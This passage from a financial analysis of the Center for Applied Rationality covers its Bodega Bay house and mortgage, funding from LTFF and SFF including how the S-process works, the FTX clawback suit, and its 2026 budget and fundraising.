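|---|---|
| Fall in venue and lodging costs | $264,138 |
| Interest | about −$35,000 |
| Maintenance | about −$36,000 |
| Depreciation | about −$29,000 |
| Apparent saving | about $164,000 |

The house probably did not cause all of the drop in venue costs. They fell by almost half in 2018, but CFAR was still renovating for part of the summer and had the house in full use for only about five months of the year. Workshop revenue also fell by more than half. CFAR was running a different mix of events, with fewer paying guests, and would probably have spent less on rent anyway. The audited accounts also cover the hosted summer camps, whose lodging needs had nothing to do with Bodega Bay. A fair test would compare the cost per guest per night over several years of similar programs, but CFAR never had several such years because the pandemic stopped in-person events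 in early 2020.

Even if CFAR was right in estimating that the house saved it $315,000 a year, the savings over 19 months of use, from August 2018 to February 2020, would have been about $500,000, less than half the cost of buying and renovating it. But BERI had paid most of that cost, and CFAR still owned the building.

### The loan and later use

CFAR pays $5,503 a month on the mortgage, or about $66,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses the house. In the first month, interest on $950,000 at 5.6% came to about $4,433, leaving $1,070 to reduce the debt. At $5,503 a month, the loan would take around 29 years to pay off, but it matures in October 2028, when CFAR must repay whatever it still owes.

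CFAR owed $897,463 on the Bodega Bay venue at the end of 2021, after reducing the debt by $14,628 that year. If it continues the same payments and does not refinance or repay early, an estimated $770,000 would come due at once in October 2028. CFAR's later total liabilities don't show whether it has refinanced or repaid early, because in 2022 it also bought the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, now called Lighthaven, and the total rose from $1.2 million to $21.4 million in a year. The amount due in 2028 would be about 44% of what CFAR paid for Bodega Bay, so a new loan or a sale should cover it if the house has kept its value. Paying from ordinary income would be much harder.

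An early use of the house was an experimental workshop in January 2019, where about a dozen alumni practised "double crux", a method for finding the underlying facts on which a disagreement depends. At 2017 rents, CFAR needed about 29 workshop days a year, or roughly six standard workshops, for the house to cover its expected running costs. CFAR has held far fewer since 2020, and its January 2026 workshop was in Texas.

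CFAR can cover part of the gap by renting the house to other groups. CFAR's *Bodega Bay Venue Rental Information* offers it for retreats, with 12 bedrooms, 50 beds and a classroom for 40 people, enough for one of CFAR's own workshops at their current size. The Surplus incubator rented it in 2026 for a retreat halfway through its program. In a comment on CFAR's Manifund application, Austin Chen called the house "fantastic" and encouraged other groups to rent it. CFAR has not published what it earns from these bookings. Its 2020 tax return lists $4,000 of rental income, less than one month's mortgage payment, but does not name the property.

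## Funding shortfalls and the funders who filled them, 2018 to 2026

CFAR did not hold its main fundraiser in autumn 2018, the year it moved into the Bodega Bay house. It had made mistakes over a community panel's handling of allegations against an alumnus, and thought it would be in poor taste to ask for money before investigating them. The previous winter's fundraiser had raised about $760,000, roughly half as much as CFAR received from all sources in the first eleven months of 2019.

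The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pool of donations that its managers grant to projects meant to improve the long-term future, filled part of the gap. In April 2019 it announced an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR, more than twice what any other recipient got in that round. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, explains the grant at length in its report on the round, *April 2019* (2019).

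Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past by spreading shared standards of argument, such as double crux, making some people already working on existential risk more effective, and giving others strong social ties to the field. He cared most about the standards of argument. He wrote that the early case for AI risk was hard to test by experiment and needed a community practised in judging such arguments by other means.

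He was much less sure about CFAR's future. Most of the founders and many early staff had left or seemed to have stepped back, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented replacements. He thought the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, and more interested in personal productivity than in finding the truth. He recommended the grant largely because he saw a good chance that CFAR would otherwise have to lay off many of its staff. He hoped to have a firmer opinion by the next round.

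The grant was therefore closer to a small rescue than an endorsement. CFAR spent about $140,000 a month in 2019, so $150,000 lasted roughly five weeks and could prevent layoffs only alongside other money. Habryka also disclosed a conflict of interest, because he worked on LessWrong, then a project hosted by CFAR, and was technically a CFAR employee. He said that this did not stop him from criticising CFAR, and his long list of doubts makes that believable, though he was slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals who worked in the same building.

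In August 2019 LTFF recommended another $150,000. An anonymous donor paid it before the fund could, and the fund withdrew its recommendation, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants paid mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $110,000 that month. The three grants came to $410,000, a little over half of what the last winter drive had raised.

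### Twelve months of money

By December 2019 CFAR knew that it was also losing Open Philanthropy, which had been paying about $500,000 a year. CFAR counted what it had left:

- $650,000 in cash
- $575,000 in grants it expected to receive
- about $215,000 that MIRI owed it for joint programs

CFAR had or firmly expected to receive $1,440,000. It expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, which gave it about 12.5 months of runway, the time it could keep operating on that money. It aimed for 18 months, which would have taken $2,070,000, so it was $630,000 short.

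The $115,000 is probably CFAR's expected spending minus its workshop income. In 2019 it spent about $140,000 a month and earned about $22,000 a month from workshops, which leaves $118,000. The forecast therefore depended on workshops continuing to sell.

CFAR's runway also depended on grants it had not yet received. Cash alone would have lasted less than six months. CFAR did not itemise the expected grants, but their total equals Open Philanthropy's $375,000 exit grant plus the $200,000 that SFF had announced for late 2019. If those were the grants it meant, over a quarter of its runway came from Open Philanthropy, which was ending its support.

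The fundraiser that followed ran from 18 December 2019 to 15 January 2020. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, then CFAR's executive director, wrote in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* (2019) that donations were "unusually valuable at the moment" because uncertain funding made it hard for CFAR to make long-term plans and promises. The target was $200,000 and the stretch goal was $650,000, almost exactly the amount needed to reach 18 months.

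CFAR raised $225,552. This beat the target but paid for only two more months of operation, and it was less than a third of the total from two winters earlier. CFAR may have lost some regular donors by skipping the previous year's drive. The 2017 appeal had also offered donors more to fund, with a full schedule of free programs and a house about to open. Individual donors could no longer make up for the loss of a large institutional funder. They had also given little in the months before the drive. CFAR attributed 84% of its 2019 income up to December to grants and the rest to workshops.

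The pandemic then stopped the workshops. In June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical, during which its staff spent time reading and considered running online workshops, mentoring by video and working for other organisations. By September it was testing a coaching program. The pause reduced spending on food, travel and lodging, but it also ended the workshop income that CFAR had included in its forecast.

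### SFF and the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) became CFAR's most important known funder after Open Philanthropy's support ended. SFF describes itself as a website for collecting and evaluating applications, and its assessors change regularly. It turns their opinions into funding amounts using a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process".

Each assessor, called a "recommender", states how much each additional dollar to an applicant would be worth. Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 4, and values the same amounts for group B at 6 and 3. With $200,000 to give, the recommender would give $100,000 to each group. Another $100,000 would go to A, because 4 is more than 3.

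The funders similarly rate the recommenders by how much they value letting each one direct more of the money. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the budget. Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers during the round, and the funders can adjust the results before setting final amounts.

The method favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes, so one or two enthusiastic recommenders can be enough to secure a large grant. In the rounds that funded CFAR from late 2019 to early 2021, any recommender could also veto a grant's official endorsement, so no recommender vetoed the endorsement of CFAR's grants.

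The amounts below for late 2019 to 2021 come from three Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announcements: *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). These amounts are recommendations, and SFF warned that a few might fall through for practical reasons. The first amount below comes from the timeline and the last from CFAR.

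| Round | Who paid | For CFAR itself |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | SFF | $110,000 |
| Late 2019 | SFF $150,000, Tallinn $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | SFF $212,000, Jed McCaleb $23,000, Tallinn $19,000 | $254,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn | $1,207,000 |
| Spring 2025 | SFF | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1,921,000 |

McCaleb is a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who funded several SFF rounds. The 2020 grants totaled slightly more than the $225,000 a year that CFAR had planned to request. The 2021 grant was larger than any general support grant from Open Philanthropy. It would have paid for more than ten months at CFAR's old rate of spending, though CFAR was not running workshops at the time.

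SFF did not publish its reasons for individual grants, so the $1.2 million has no explanation comparable to Habryka's. The recommenders were also close to CFAR. Andrew Critch, a CFAR co-founder, took part in the late 2019 round, and Habryka took part in that round and the next two that funded CFAR. SFF did not explain in its announcements how it handled such ties.

CFAR reported receiving $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in the second quarter of 2025, but SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list CFAR among the recipients. SFF pays some applicants an advance, called a Speculation Grant, before a round ends. The $150,000 may have been an advance to CFAR that was not followed by a final recommendation, but this is a guess.

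### Money that only passed through CFAR

Other SFF grants named CFAR as the receiving charity but were for projects it hosted. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn gave $1,055,000 for LessWrong. For the second half, SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists planned grants of $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

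These three grants add up to $1,935,000, slightly more than the total in the table above. About 62% of the $3.1 million that SFF's 2021 rounds assigned to CFAR as a legal entity was for work other than CFAR's own. CFAR's tax returns for the early 2020s combine all of this money, so a rise in income or assets in those years could easily reflect Lightcone's growth rather than CFAR's workshops. By 2025 Lightcone was receiving SFF's grants directly.

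Hosting also brought CFAR into the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. On 13 May 2024, FTX and several related companies sued CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case as an action to recover money or property under section 548 of the US bankruptcy code. This section lets a bankrupt company reclaim certain payments from the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, including some it made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. A charity can face such a claim without having done anything wrong, because donors normally get nothing of financial value for their gifts.

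The dispute seems to have been over money meant for Lightcone, because two Lightcone companies were defendants alongside CFAR. One of them, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, shares its name with the Berkeley inn that CFAR bought in 2022. In June 2024 FTX agreed to give CFAR and the Lightcone companies more time to respond, and the court had scheduled a first conference for 17 July. CFAR's published budget for 2026 has no item for the case, so CFAR probably did not expect to pay a settlement from its own funds that year.

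### A different reason to give

CFAR's own activity in these years was modest. It ran the free Czech workshops in 2022 and for a time funded "telos projects", rationality projects that alumni and others felt strongly about. Few groups booked the Bodega Bay house, which cost more than it earned. When CFAR resumed regular workshops in 2025, it had to decide whom to ask for money.

In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) attributes a large majority of the donations from 2012 to 2020 to people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help with AI risk in some other way. This fits the reasons Open Philanthropy and LTFF published at the time. CFAR's appeal to effective altruists also helped it sell workshop places, and Salamon adds that the instructors presented themselves as having special knowledge worth paying for.

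Salamon has dropped all three appeals. She mainly objects that they let CFAR grow on money and effort from people who could not see whether it was doing any good. Someone who attends a workshop can judge within months whether it helped, but someone who donates to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe may never find out, and CFAR could put years of money and effort into work that does more harm than good. She also worries that guests who learn to follow instructors because of vague promises about the distant future will be easier for a cult leader to exploit.

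Salamon now hopes for donations from people whom CFAR has helped, who feel at home there or who want the experiment to happen. She is wary of effective altruists looking for a proven way to turn money into lives saved. Relying on the donors she prefers should make it easier to notice when a workshop fails its guests. But it would not reveal when a workshop has little effect on anyone else, because guests can still value it. CFAR also gives up the argument that had brought in most of its money, and Salamon admits that it has no "demonstrated-to-work plan" for supporting itself without that argument.

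CFAR has not completely broken with its old funders. It received $150,000 through SFF, which exists to support work on humanity's long-term survival, and $166,000 from a private donor in the third quarter of 2025. Almost half of the $316,000 total came through SFF.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and wrote its handbook, objected publicly to the restart. He wrote that some staff had agendas, often unstated, which could put participants' best interests in second or third place or lower, and that he did not trust assurances that this had changed. He said he was being as specific as he could, but gave no examples. Salamon replied that she had always felt a duty of care towards participants, and that when she had a particular aim, such as recruiting someone for AI safety, she had generally told them. She accepted that CFAR had made a mistake in how it shaped the thinking of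 groups.

Her fundraising post supports part of Sabien's account. She wrote that the participants she used to consider most worth her attention were mostly those who might do good AI safety work, donate to CFAR or an effective altruist organisation, or help spread its culture. CFAR's need for recruits and donors therefore influenced whom she noticed. This is a milder charge than Sabien's, and it does not show whether anyone was harmed.

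The conflict was clearest at the AIRCS workshops, which MIRI was funding while looking for people to hire. One person who helped run the workshops recalled deep personal conversations with participants, followed by meetings where staff quickly ruled some of them out. This person thought the staff had handled the tension well and knew of no one they had mistreated.

### The budget for 2026

The new CFAR is much cheaper to run. Its instructors and curriculum developers, mostly full-time before 2020, now work a few hours a week for hourly pay, and it no longer has an office. Salamon thinks this arrangement is healthier for them. The arrangement also makes closing CFAR easier to consider, since few people depend on it for a living.

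In December 2025 CFAR had about $129,000, enough for roughly four months. Its forecast for 2026 in *What’s going on at CFAR?* comes to this:

| Item | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|
| Administration | −$72,000 |
| Bodega Bay house, all costs | −$285,000 |
| Bookings of the house by other groups | +$200,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | −$130,600 |
| Curriculum development | −$25,000 |
| Shortfall | −$312,600 |

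The workshop figure is based on four workshops each losing $28,400, as the November 2025 workshop did. That comes to $113,600, and the other $17,000 is presumably for renting a venue in Texas in January. CFAR also expected to save $35,000 to $65,000 by using its own house, but the table leaves this out because it is rent CFAR would avoid paying.

CFAR said it needed about $200,000 in donations to reach the end of 2026 comfortably. Together with the $129,000 in hand, those donations would cover the shortfall and leave about $16,000. The bookings were the riskiest part of the forecast, because few groups had rented the house since 2020. If bookings brought in half as much as CFAR hoped, the shortfall would grow by $100,000. Some increase in bookings was plausible, because new caretakers were improving the house and working out what outside groups wanted.

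CFAR's winter fundraiser had a basic target of $125,000 and a higher one of $200,000. CFAR also expected SFF to contribute, probably through matching funds, which SFF had introduced in 2025 to make organisations less dependent on it. The funder promises to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a limit, so an organisation that attracts few other donors gets little of the money.

The fundraiser fell short of its goal. In an update on Manifund, CFAR did not give the total raised, but said all of it had gone to staff working on the January 2026 workshop and the one planned for September. By then CFAR was well behind its plan for four workshops in the year. If workshops lost money at the November rate, holding two fewer would save about $57,000, so the delay may have eased the shortage.

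CFAR's last reserve is the house. Salamon wrote that selling it would pay for a few years at the current level of spending, though she does not want to. Her estimate seems about right. If the house sold for its 2018 price and CFAR has kept to its payment schedule, around $900,000 would be left after repaying the loan, before fees. Without the house, the planned shortfall would be about $228,000 a year, plus rent for workshops, so the money would last three or four years. If CFAR still cannot support itself on the new terms, Salamon plans to close it rather than return to the old terms.
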